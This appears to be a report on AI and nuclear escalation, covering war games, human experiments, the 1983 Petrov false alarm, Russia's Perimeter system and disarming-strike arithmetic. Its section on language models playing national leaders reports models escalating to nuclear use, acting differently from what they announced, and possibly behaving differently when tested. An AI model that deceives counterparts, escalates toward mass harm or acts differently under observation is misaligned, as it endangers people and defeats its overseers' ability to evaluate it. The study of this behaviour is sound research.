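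RAND drew mixed lessons about unmanned forces from the game. It thought that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones, which fits Lindsay's point that a state reveals little about its willingness to suffer when it sends machines. But it also thought that allies might not see the replacement of crews by machines as a weaker commitment. In other games, national-security professionals showed more restraint when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. However, the other side may also shoot at drones more readily, as China did in step 5. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation, still calls the effect of unmanned forces on leaders' readiness to use force unclear.

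RAND thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. The American and Japanese side was closer to the safer arrangement, but Fukuda notes that this left the initiative to China. One game is weak evidence that caution is a losing strategy, since different players might have ignored the destroyer or stopped after the cargo ship, but a government could still draw that conclusion.

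### AI models as rival leaders

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight imaginary countries. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that all five escalated to some degree and that arms races began even from neutral starting conditions. Peaceful actions were still more common. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that violent and nuclear attacks were rare, though most of the models produced some.

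Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave newer models a much longer and more detailed crisis. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, set Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads and a small army, the other 347 warheads and a huge army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, which makes 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went like this:

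1. Each model assessed the crisis, its opponent's honesty and its own skill at judging both.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it would do and then chose what it would really do, which could be different. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had chosen.
4. The program gave territory to the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and reduced both sides' forces.
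5. After a nuclear-level choice, there was a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that pushed the action up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

The models chose from 30 options, which they saw as descriptions without numbers. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The others ranged from returning to the starting positions, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. A side won outright if it gained five points of territory.

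In every game, at least one side made nuclear signals, such as moving nuclear weapons forward or announcing that it was considering using them. In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. In 16 games (76%), at least one reached what he counts as a threat to the enemy's cities. An all-out attack happened three times.

Payne's figure for nuclear use is probably a little too high. He counts every choice from "Limited Nuclear Use" upwards, but two of the higher options are threats, in which a state targets cities or prepares a final strike without firing anything. He mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if nobody used one later in those games, 17 of the 21 games would still involve nuclear use, a very large share given that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

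The table compares the models. Each model filled 14 places, counting both sides of its game against itself. The win counts exclude those games.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals or more | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Limited nuclear use or more | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Threat to cities or more | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| All-out attack | 0 | 1 | 2, both through accidents |
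| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Claude threatened cities most often but never launched an all-out attack. At low stakes, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At medium stakes, where nuclear weapons come in, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time. Gemini did what it said only half the time, and it was the only model to choose an all-out attack deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game.

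GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, where it reached the level of nuclear use in one place out of six and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached that level in all eight places and won six. This change is too large to be luck, but the gap of three places between Claude and GPT-5.2 in the second row of the table could be. In one 12-turn game, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

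Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. The opponent reduced its level of force after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at the level of nuclear use, Payne gives the rate as 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another. He doesn't say how often opponents backed down without a threat, so it's unclear whether the threats helped.

Payne also reports a modest advantage for the side he designated as the aggressor, which won 10 of the 18 games between different models. If both sides were equally likely to win, the aggressor would win at least 10 of 18 games about 41% of the time. The label was also unrelated to firing first, because both sides always moved simultaneously.

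### Why the models escalated

Payne's rules rewarded escalation: the side that went further gained ground every turn, so a concession could only lose ground. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne finds remarkable and somewhat alarming, but a competent player would probably avoid them too under those rules. Payne did not run the game with human players for comparison. His rules also treated nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could still win.

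The deadlines made this worse. If a nuclear strike gains three points and provokes a reply that costs four, it is worth making only on the last turn, when no reply can arrive. On the final turn of a contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and won with a limited nuclear strike. A real crisis has no such final turn, because the enemy's submarines could still fire back.

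A leader who expects to be overthrown may still act as if there were no next turn, so the result isn't only an effect of the rules. In the crisis model from the discussion of flash war, a leader facing certain defeat places almost no value on continued peace. If that value, v, is 0 and the other numbers come from the first row of the table there, striking is worth 0.25 and waiting at most 0.15, however unlikely an enemy attack is. This motive for striking is closer to Horowitz's fear of losing than to a fear of fast weapons, and Payne did not vary the speed of either side's weapons.

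The prompts also contributed to the all-out attacks. In the scenario behind two of the three, Payne told the models that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". This assumes the link from speed to striking first, which such a game might otherwise test. The third attack came in a scenario about the survival of the government, where the prompt ended with the statement that "all options must be considered". The wording did not fully determine the models' choices, however. Claude opened one game in the first-strike scenario by ordering its forces back to their starting positions, because its intelligence was only moderately reliable, and it eventually won.

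Dustin League and William Dawson (2026), of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, got very different behaviour from a looser game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* AI models played Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, and could write any move they liked and set their own goals. They held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red got new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear attacks occurred only when Red had an explicit order to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game differed from Payne's in the free choice of moves and the lack of set goals, and they say they don't know which of these mattered.

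Others attribute this to the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that writing on nuclear strategy contains a lot about threats and resolve but little about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, while their private doubts rarely reach a model's training data. Payne instead suspects the part of training in which people's ratings of a model's answers teach it to prefer restraint. He thinks this gave GPT-5.2 a high but not absolute threshold for escalation.

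Payne's games suggest that neither the rules nor the models fully explain the outcomes. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of an alliance crisis without going beyond nuclear signals, while two copies of Claude, in a different scenario, reached nuclear use by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. Rules that always pushed players into nuclear war would not have allowed the long game. A fixed disposition can't explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently in games with deadlines. Payne used different scenarios for those games, so part of the change may come from their more frightening stories. But he reports that GPT-5.2 had held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered.

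The models' roughly 780,000 words of written reasons don't settle the matter either, because such explanations can be unreliable. League and Dawson found that France invaded Russia in 1812 in every one of a set of Napoleonic games, whatever had happened before. Payne's two states resemble the Cold War powers closely enough that his models may also have been repeating history. However, a model repeating the Cold War should have stopped short of nuclear use, as the real leaders did.

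Small changes to a test may also matter. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an extension of Rivera's study that added slight de-escalation measures for a model likely to escalate, and cautions that the results don't show that models are inherently escalatory or de-escalatory. Payne ran all his games in English, while *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether the cultural associations of Japanese would strengthen restraint. The title of another study, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), suggests that models may behave differently under test, and if they do, their choices in a test are a poor guide to their choices in a headquarters. Payne's three models have also been superseded, as he expected, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were never their makers' most capable models.

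### Experiments with people

A trial that CSIS ran in early 2023 comes closest to showing whether people act differently when they think the enemy has better AI. CSIS randomly varied what experienced players knew about a rival great power's use of AI and observed how they handled a crisis. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. Players mostly tried to combine instruments such as diplomacy, economic pressure and influence campaigns.

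This is modest evidence against the claim that AI makes leaders quicker to attack. War games are expensive to repeat, so a small effect could easily go unnoticed. The players also faced a rival with more or less AI, which is a vaguer threat than a rival whose weapons could destroy their air force within the hour. Horowitz's fear of losing at machine speed depends on leaders believing in that more specific threat.

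A game in December 2023 suggests that AI could fail by being too cautious. The National Security Institute at George Mason University had a human team and a generative AI system each play the US National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions, in a crisis over Taiwan. The team playing China raised the pressure on both. According to the institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), it attacked when it faced the AI council, which had been cautious, and backed down against the human one. GPT-5.2 had a similar problem in Payne's games without deadlines, where opponents learned that they could escalate against it safely. With only one game per council, the difference could be due to chance, or to the Chinese team respecting a machine less. But the danger for deterrence here is that an AI adviser may look weak, whereas people usually worry that it would be too aggressive.

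An AI adviser can also slow its users down. In a workshop on a Taiwan crisis, the organisers offered experts a hypothetical assistant that could propose military options and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked so that they could judge its recommendations (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Goldfarb and Lindsay expect prediction to create this kind of extra work. This work probably shrinks with practice, since the staff who used Maven every day did not question it in the same way before the strike on Minab.

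Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz studied whether deliberately automating nuclear launches makes nuclear threats more believable. The idea comes from Schelling, who compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a small prize may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. If a machine launches by itself, the leader can't back down at the last moment. In *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) ran survey experiments in which British members of Parliament and members of the public judged a nuclear threat with or without an automated system behind it. They found that automation could make the threat more credible and more effective. The published version, *Delegating Destruction*, appeared in January 2026.

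In an article for War on the Rocks, they imagine Russia invading Estonia or Poland and threatening nuclear war if NATO intervenes. Suppose NATO values stopping the invasion at 10 and puts the cost of a nuclear attack at 100. The threat works only if intervening would raise the chance of a nuclear attack by more than 10 percentage points. NATO might put that chance at 5% if a person had to give the order, and intervene, but at 50% if a machine would fire automatically, and stay out. If the machine were so unreliable that it had a 45% chance of firing even if NATO stayed out, intervening would add only 5 points, and the threat would fail again. So an automated threat works only if the victim trusts the machine not to fire by mistake. (These numbers are invented and the last case is extreme.)

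Automation of this kind could protect a country as well as help an aggressor, since a credible promise to retaliate may deter an attack. In both cases, an accident remains possible for as long as the system is switched on. A survey can measure how convincing people find a threat on paper, but the respondents risked nothing by doubting it. A real government would also have to judge whether the machine existed and worked as its owner claimed, and a wrong judgment by NATO could not be undone for the people of Estonia. Automating conventional weapons may send a weaker version of the same signal. In the RAND game, players put their systems on more autonomous settings to show resolve, but China did not visibly respond when the American and Japanese ships did so near the Senkakus.

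The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* considers a nuclear response to AI-guided drone swarms. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can wreck electronics over a wide area, so a state losing to such swarms might be tempted to use one. For the study, the Washington think tank worked with NATO's chief scientist and held an off-the-record workshop. Participants imagined a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked possible responses by how escalatory each would be. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered a nuclear pulse highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO to use over its own territory.

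The study concludes that using AI in an attack does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, which depends on the target, the physical damage and the number of dead. RAND's players also reacted far more strongly to the lost submarine crew than to the lost machines. But the Baltic discussion concerned NATO, which has strong conventional forces and would have been firing over its own members. A weaker nuclear power might react differently. The study also found that AI leaves more room for misperception, partly because a breakdown in a complicated system can be hard to tell from sabotage. A commander whose targeting software failed during a crisis might think the enemy had begun its attack.

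### From a simulated president to a targeting aid

The most frightening results come from games in which language models make the decisions, which is their least realistic role. Payne himself writes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, and League and Dawson expect people and machines to decide together. A military language model normally works in a window beside other information. In a promotional video from 2023, Palantir showed one answering questions next to surveillance footage of a tank. An officer who asks such a system for three ways to stop a tank has already decided that the tank should be stopped. The system influences events through the options it offers, how it ranks them and what it leaves out.

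"Black Box Warfare" reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI system for military targeting, with its interface and functions rebuilt. According to the abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier on his blog Schneier on Security, the experiments found strong evidence of aversion to the software's advice, especially where a strike would do a lot of harm to civilians. This is the opposite of the automation bias that is widely feared. Features that explained the software's recommendations reduced the aversion.

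This experiment is a much better guide to a targeting cell than a chatbot playing a president, though its results are hard to reconcile with the reports from Gaza and Minab. The participants knew that nobody would die and had no commander demanding a thousand targets by morning. People may stop being wary of a machine when they are short of time. The experiment also gives a reason for caution about explanations. An explanation that makes officers more willing to accept advice may also make them more willing to accept bad advice, unless it helps them see which advice is bad.

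*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* predicts that if machines keep getting tactical questions right, officials will give their recommendations more weight elsewhere. A model first used for targeting could therefore end up advising a president. Skill at finding launchers is no evidence of good judgement about whether to start a war, but an official who has seen a thousand correct answers may not make that distinction. There is also currently no way to verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

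Some better experiments would be inexpensive. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of a model. They would vary whether the model chooses its moves from a menu or writes its own, and whether it is given a goal or sets one. This would show whether Payne's results came mostly from the model or the game.

A similar design with officers as players could test the claim about speed. Every group would get the same crisis and the same forces. Half the groups would learn that an enemy attack could destroy their aircraft within ten minutes, and the other half within three days. Within each half, a first strike would be likely to win the war for some groups and to achieve little for others. If the groups with ten minutes attacked more often even when a first strike offered little gain, the fear of losing quickly would be dangerous by itself. If they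 attacked more often only when a first strike was likely to win, governments would have more reason to worry about overconfident advisers than about the speed of machines.

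## Nuclear forces: false alarms and the search for hidden weapons

A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. The officers who watch for these missiles have therefore worked for decades under deadlines that few other soldiers face, and their computers have given them many false warnings.

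### The alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre outside Moscow. The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites had reported an American missile launch. Four more reports followed, and the computer changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike". Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest". His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong.

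Petrov told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. The crew saw no missile in the satellites' pictures. The ground radars had picked up nothing either, and he trusted them more than the satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). Radar, however, detects a missile only well after launch. The satellite system had entered service just nine months earlier. The warning had passed 28 or 29 separate checks, which he found suspiciously clean. An attack this small also made no sense to him. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles," he told the Washington Post, as quoted in Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022).

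Even so, he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50 and relaxed only when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. The satellite had registered sunlight on high clouds as a launch.

Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Pavel Podvig runs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, and he bases his view on how the Soviet chain of command worked:

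1. The alarm probably went all the way up to the General Staff automatically, so Petrov could not have kept it from his superiors. He could only add his opinion that it was false.
2. The command centres between him and the General Staff made their own assessments.
3. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would have set up a conference call with the political leaders.
4. The most they would have done at that stage was to send a "preliminary command". In peacetime Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order, and this command made them able to.
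5. The leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. They might not have retaliated even for a single explosion, which they could have taken for an accident.

Podvig's account is more convincing because he goes through the procedure. But he relies largely on memoirs and interviews, and he accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on a warning alone. The Soviet leadership was also unusually nervous that autumn. Weeks earlier, its air force had shot down a Korean airliner suspected of spying.

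Podvig thinks the poor quality of Soviet equipment helped prevent a disaster, because operators knew it often failed. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. Simple software that carried out any valid-looking order would have put all of them on alert.

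American officers have also rejected false warnings because of information that the warning system lacked. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a Soviet attack while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York. In 1979 computer errors produced a false warning of 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles, and crews began preparing bombers for take-off before radars and satellites showed that there were none.

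A modern warning system would make fewer such errors, but its operators would also have less practice in doubting it. If Petrov's satellites had worked perfectly for ten years, he would have had one less reason to call the alarm false. Horowitz points out that nobody has data from a large number of real nuclear attacks to train an AI warning program. Its developers would have to use simulated attacks, and the program might fail in conditions they left out, such as an unusual angle of the sun.

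### Perimeter, the "dead hand"

Soviet planners also feared an attack that would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for passing on a launch order after ordinary communications had failed. It still exists in some form, and experts disagree about how much of it works without people.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, gave the most alarming description. Bruce Blair, a researcher at the Brookings Institution in Washington, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system. In his account it would work like this:

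1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a radio station in a bunker south of Moscow. The message includes part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Equipment there watches for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If it detects both, it composes a launch order and sends it to special rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads.
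4. These rockets launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order.
5. The nuclear missiles fire without any action by their local crews.

American intelligence saw a test of this chain on 13 November 1984, when two missiles flew 40 minutes apart. The first was the radio rocket, which transmitted the launch order to the second. Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present, to carry out "certain mechanical procedures".

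The test confirmed that a rocket can relay a launch order. The dispute is over what happens at step 3. Podvig says that Perimeter is only a communication system and that the Soviet Union never built an automatic one. His main evidence, in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006), is a 1985 Communist Party document in which an official, Oleg Belyakov, complains that a proposal for fully automated retaliation has not received enough attention. Belyakov would hardly have complained if the armed forces already had such a system. He also wanted to tell the enemy about it, since a secret system could not deter an attack.

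In his 2025 paper, Podvig is a little more cautious. He writes that it is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve command post have, but he thinks one of them would still have to assess the situation before ordering a launch. So the disagreement is about whether the small team in the bunker can refuse. Horowitz reports a third version, in which the system passes authority to local commanders if the General Staff doesn't respond, and notes that scholars also dispute whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The blog post *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* translates a report by the Russian news agency Interfax that Perimeter has been modernised, so its exact design still matters.

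A system like this can make a false alarm less dangerous, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning and can wait to see whether anything lands. But the General Staff would switch the system on in a crisis, when mistakes are most likely.

The United States responded to the same fear by giving launch authority to human commanders. According to Blair, they had permission from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the government and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. A commander can notice that a report makes no sense, as Petrov did, but can also panic.

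### Less time to decide

AI could put pressure on nuclear decisions even if no one installs it in a nuclear system, because a state that fears losing a conventional war within hours has a reason to adopt launch on warning or to delegate launch authority in advance. Horowitz adds that people in a hurry rely on what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, or quick, intuitive thinking, which makes a machine's confident answer especially tempting. A government that trusted its warning software completely might also cut the number of officers on watch, leaving no one to question a false alarm as Petrov did.

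The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. According to Podvig, the American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos, so planners expected enough of their own missiles to survive. Soviet radars stood on Soviet territory and could not detect an attack early enough to leave much time for a decision, and satellites added little time. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to move towards launching while an attack was still under way, but only after the first explosions.

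Russia's published doctrine has since gone further. The 2020 version allows Russia to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies, and a change in November 2024 extended this to a mass launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to leave an attacker uncertain, because the geography that made launch on warning unattractive hasn't changed. But a rival has to plan for the possibility that Russia would follow the doctrine, and the Soviet computer also labelled its false warning of five missiles "reliable".

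### Hidden weapons that are easier to find

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate, so a country has to keep some of its weapons safe from a first strike. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that this is getting harder. ("Counterforce" means attacking the enemy's weapons rather than its cities.) They describe three traditional methods of protection: burying missiles in hardened silos, hiding them on vehicles and submarines, and having many of them.

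More accurate warheads have made missile silos more vulnerable. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017, according to the Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. The improvement comes mostly from better guidance, and little of it is due to AI. Small gains in accuracy matter a great deal because the distance at which a nuclear explosion destroys a hard target grows only with the cube root of its power. Halving the average miss therefore lets an attacker use a warhead with an eighth of the power to the same effect.

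AI matters more for weapons that move. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have produced far more data than people can examine. Press (2023) explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that AI can pick out a launcher or a submarine from the background noise. Underwater drones could also wait at narrow passages, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and report submarines that pass through.

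Lieber and Press themselves call finding mobile forces "a major challenge". The danger is also not entirely new, since at times during the Cold War the US Navy was following every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Their policy conclusion deserves more doubt than their account of the technology. They want the United States to improve its ability to destroy enemy arsenals, which would give it better options in a war. But they acknowledge that this would also add to the fear that makes rivals build more weapons and keep them on higher alert.

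In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, warn that AI might find ways of defeating nuclear forces faster than a country could modify them. Construction of America's first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. In November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that had undermined American military superiority, but they noted that a country with such a breakthrough would keep it secret.

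### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker destroys each one independently with probability p, the chance that none survives is p^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 20 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 12% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
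| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 hidden weapons, and those chances are independent, it will almost certainly fail to destroy them all. Raising the chance to 99% makes complete success about sixty times more likely. A country can therefore feel safe for years while its rival's sensors improve, and then become vulnerable rather quickly.

The last column shows why Lieber and Press think cutting arsenals can now be dangerous. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher has little hope of disarming a country with 100 launchers but a much better chance against one with 20. A small nuclear power such as North Korea fears being in this position, which suggests why it would want to build more launchers.

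Better AI improves only part of p, the chance of destroying each launcher, because the attacker has to find the launcher and then hit it. If the attacker finds 97% of launchers and hits 98% of those, p is about 95%. To reach 99%, it needs about 99.5% at both. Press calculates that two modern American land-based warheads have about a 96% chance of destroying a silo, up from 79% in 1985. Even if an attacker with that hit rate knew the location of every target, it would have less than a 2% chance of destroying all 100.

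The independence assumption leaves out the most important risk, that one cause can affect many launchers at once. Cloud, a decoy or a spy's warning could save dozens together, while a stolen map of hiding places could lead to the destruction of them all. Suppose that p is 99% on half of all days and 91% on the other half. The average is still 95%, but the chance that no launcher survives is now about 18%, thirty times the figure in the table. AI makes such dependence more likely, since one program would be searching for all the launchers. If it learns to recognise one launcher under a net, it can probably recognise the others, but it will miss every launcher hidden by a kind of camouflage it can't detect.

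The calculation also does not account for what must happen after the attack: a surviving launcher has to receive an order, and its missile has to work and get past any defences. If each survivor has only an even chance of delivering a warhead, an attacker who destroys 95% of launchers has about an 8% chance of suffering no retaliation.

An 8% chance of escaping retaliation still leaves a 92% chance of suffering it, which would deter any sane attacker in peacetime. Experts disagree about how reassuring this is. According to Press, optimists think a small risk of losing a couple of cities is enough to deter almost anyone. Pessimists think deterrence has to work on an enraged or desperate leader in the middle of a war, so retaliation must be practically certain. Nearly every nuclear-armed government has sided with the pessimists when planning its own forces. China was the exception for many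 years, but it has since begun to build a much larger arsenal.

The Soviet Union assumed, according to a document Podvig cites, that only about 15% of its mobile launchers would survive an attack and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet planners considered that enough, so they felt little pressure to use their missiles before losing them.

A government may nevertheless fear a tiny chance of being disarmed, because it doesn't know p. The value depends on the enemy's secret sensors and software, so the government has to guess, and if it guesses 95%, the true figure could easily be 99%. It also knows that the enemy might attack without expecting to destroy every launcher. If the enemy's leaders thought nuclear war was inevitable, they might prefer to face 5 launchers instead of 100. In the threshold model from the discussion of flash war, better tracking improves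 the outcome a government expects if it strikes first and worsens the outcome it expects if it is struck. Both changes lower the level of fear at which it attacks.

### From finding a launcher to hitting it

Horowitz gives several reasons to think that hidden weapons will stay hard to destroy. The most important is that a launcher keeps moving after somebody has spotted it. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile needs 15 minutes to arrive, the launcher can by then be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was spotted, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If analysts need another 10 minutes to process the picture and pass on the location, the radius grows to almost 17 kilometres and the area to about 870 square kilometres.

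So software that removed the 10-minute delay would cut the search area by nearly two-thirds, which is a large gain. But the missile's flight time would remain. If one warhead destroyed any launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker would still need at least 11 warheads for each launcher, or 1,100 for a hundred of them. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. (The speeds and distances here are illustrative, and a launcher that has to stay on roads has fewer places to go.)

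An attacker could shrink the area by sending the missile new directions in flight. The United States generally avoids this with nuclear weapons because an enemy could hack a weapon that accepts outside signals. Press quotes an American expert who wished that enemies would let their weapons accept such signals, because "we'd be in there in a minute". Conventional weapons have fewer such restrictions. A drone that waits near a launcher's garage has almost no flight time, and Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 showed that small drones can get that close to nuclear forces.

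Submarines are also hard to find with underwater drones. A drone has to be quiet, last for months on a small battery and report what it hears, although radio waves barely travel through seawater. Horowitz thinks that watching even the narrow passages used by British and Chinese submarines would take very many sensors, and that progress would depend on batteries and electronics as much as on AI.

Countries can also use AI to hide their weapons. Edward Geist of RAND has argued that it may be as good at deceiving sensors as at interpreting them. Press replies that machine learning is made for finding faint patterns in noise, so deception should get harder as data accumulate. He adds that even sceptics expect those who operate nuclear forces to become less confident that their weapons are safe. That expected loss of confidence matters more than who is right about the technology, because a government's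 fear pushes it towards a hair-trigger posture.

Faster detection could make leaders calmer. If software recognised a launch two minutes sooner, a president with ten minutes to decide would have twelve, and could wait for a second kind of sensor to confirm the report. Petrov would have benefited from software that immediately compared satellite data with radar data. The benefit of faster detection lasts only if the armed forces leave the extra minutes to the decision-maker rather than using them to plan a faster response.

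### Trust in the machine and trust in the submarines

Horowitz (2026) suggests that people who worry about the technology and people who don't could both be right, at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first and then too little (a stage he calls the trust gap), before experience brings their trust into line with how well it works.

In nuclear warning, the danger at the first stage is that an officer believes a false alarm. A trust gap creates the opposite danger, that leaders ignore a program that could have exposed a false alarm in time. Horowitz's historical example of a trust gap comes from the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though quicker breech-loading ones were ready, which probably hurt their army's performance. He also accepts that a small trust gap may be useful in missile warning as protection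 against automation bias. The Soviet command centres that ignored the mistaken alert order had such a gap, though their distrust was largely deserved.

Nuclear forces may be unable to reach the third stage. People learn how far to trust a calculator or a car's navigation by using it thousands of times and seeing the results. Warning officers see false alarms, but no warning system has faced a real nuclear attack, so the officers can't learn how often their systems would miss one. AI models also change every few months, and experience with one is only a rough guide to the next.

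Horowitz's main prediction is that governments will take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that they can retaliate. A country whose submarines would survive an attack gains little from a faster but less reliable launch system. North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted, and he thinks Russia's sense of conventional weakness helps explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo that Vladimir Putin described in 2018. Dictators have a further motive to automate, because they may not trust their officers to obey and could see an officer's independent judgment as a flaw.

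Soviet history partly supports the prediction. Soviet planners were willing to absorb an attack before retaliating while American missiles were inaccurate, but moved to a quicker response as those missiles improved. The American record fits less well, because the United States kept the option of launching on warning and, by Blair's account, gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, even though the Soviet Union could seldom find its submarines. Confidence in retaliation probably makes risky automation less attractive but does not rule it out, since armed forces also keep dangerous procedures out of habit or to destroy enemy missiles before more are launched.

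### Promises to keep people in control

Several governments have promised that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 said that the United States would keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using them. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

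That makes four governments. Horowitz doesn't list Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea among them, although Russia has one of the two largest arsenals and the system most like an automatic trigger. He expects countries that fear a strike on their leaders to be the least willing to sign such a promise, though it would make the most difference in those countries.

The promises are political statements, and a new government can drop them. Biden left office two months after his meeting with Xi. Other countries can't check them, because a launch system with a person in it looks the same from outside as one without. Even a sincere promise can be disbelieved. In 1982 the Soviet Union pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and Podvig writes that it had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike on American strategic forces. The United States was sceptical because it had interpreted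 the Soviet missile programme as an attempt to gain that capability.

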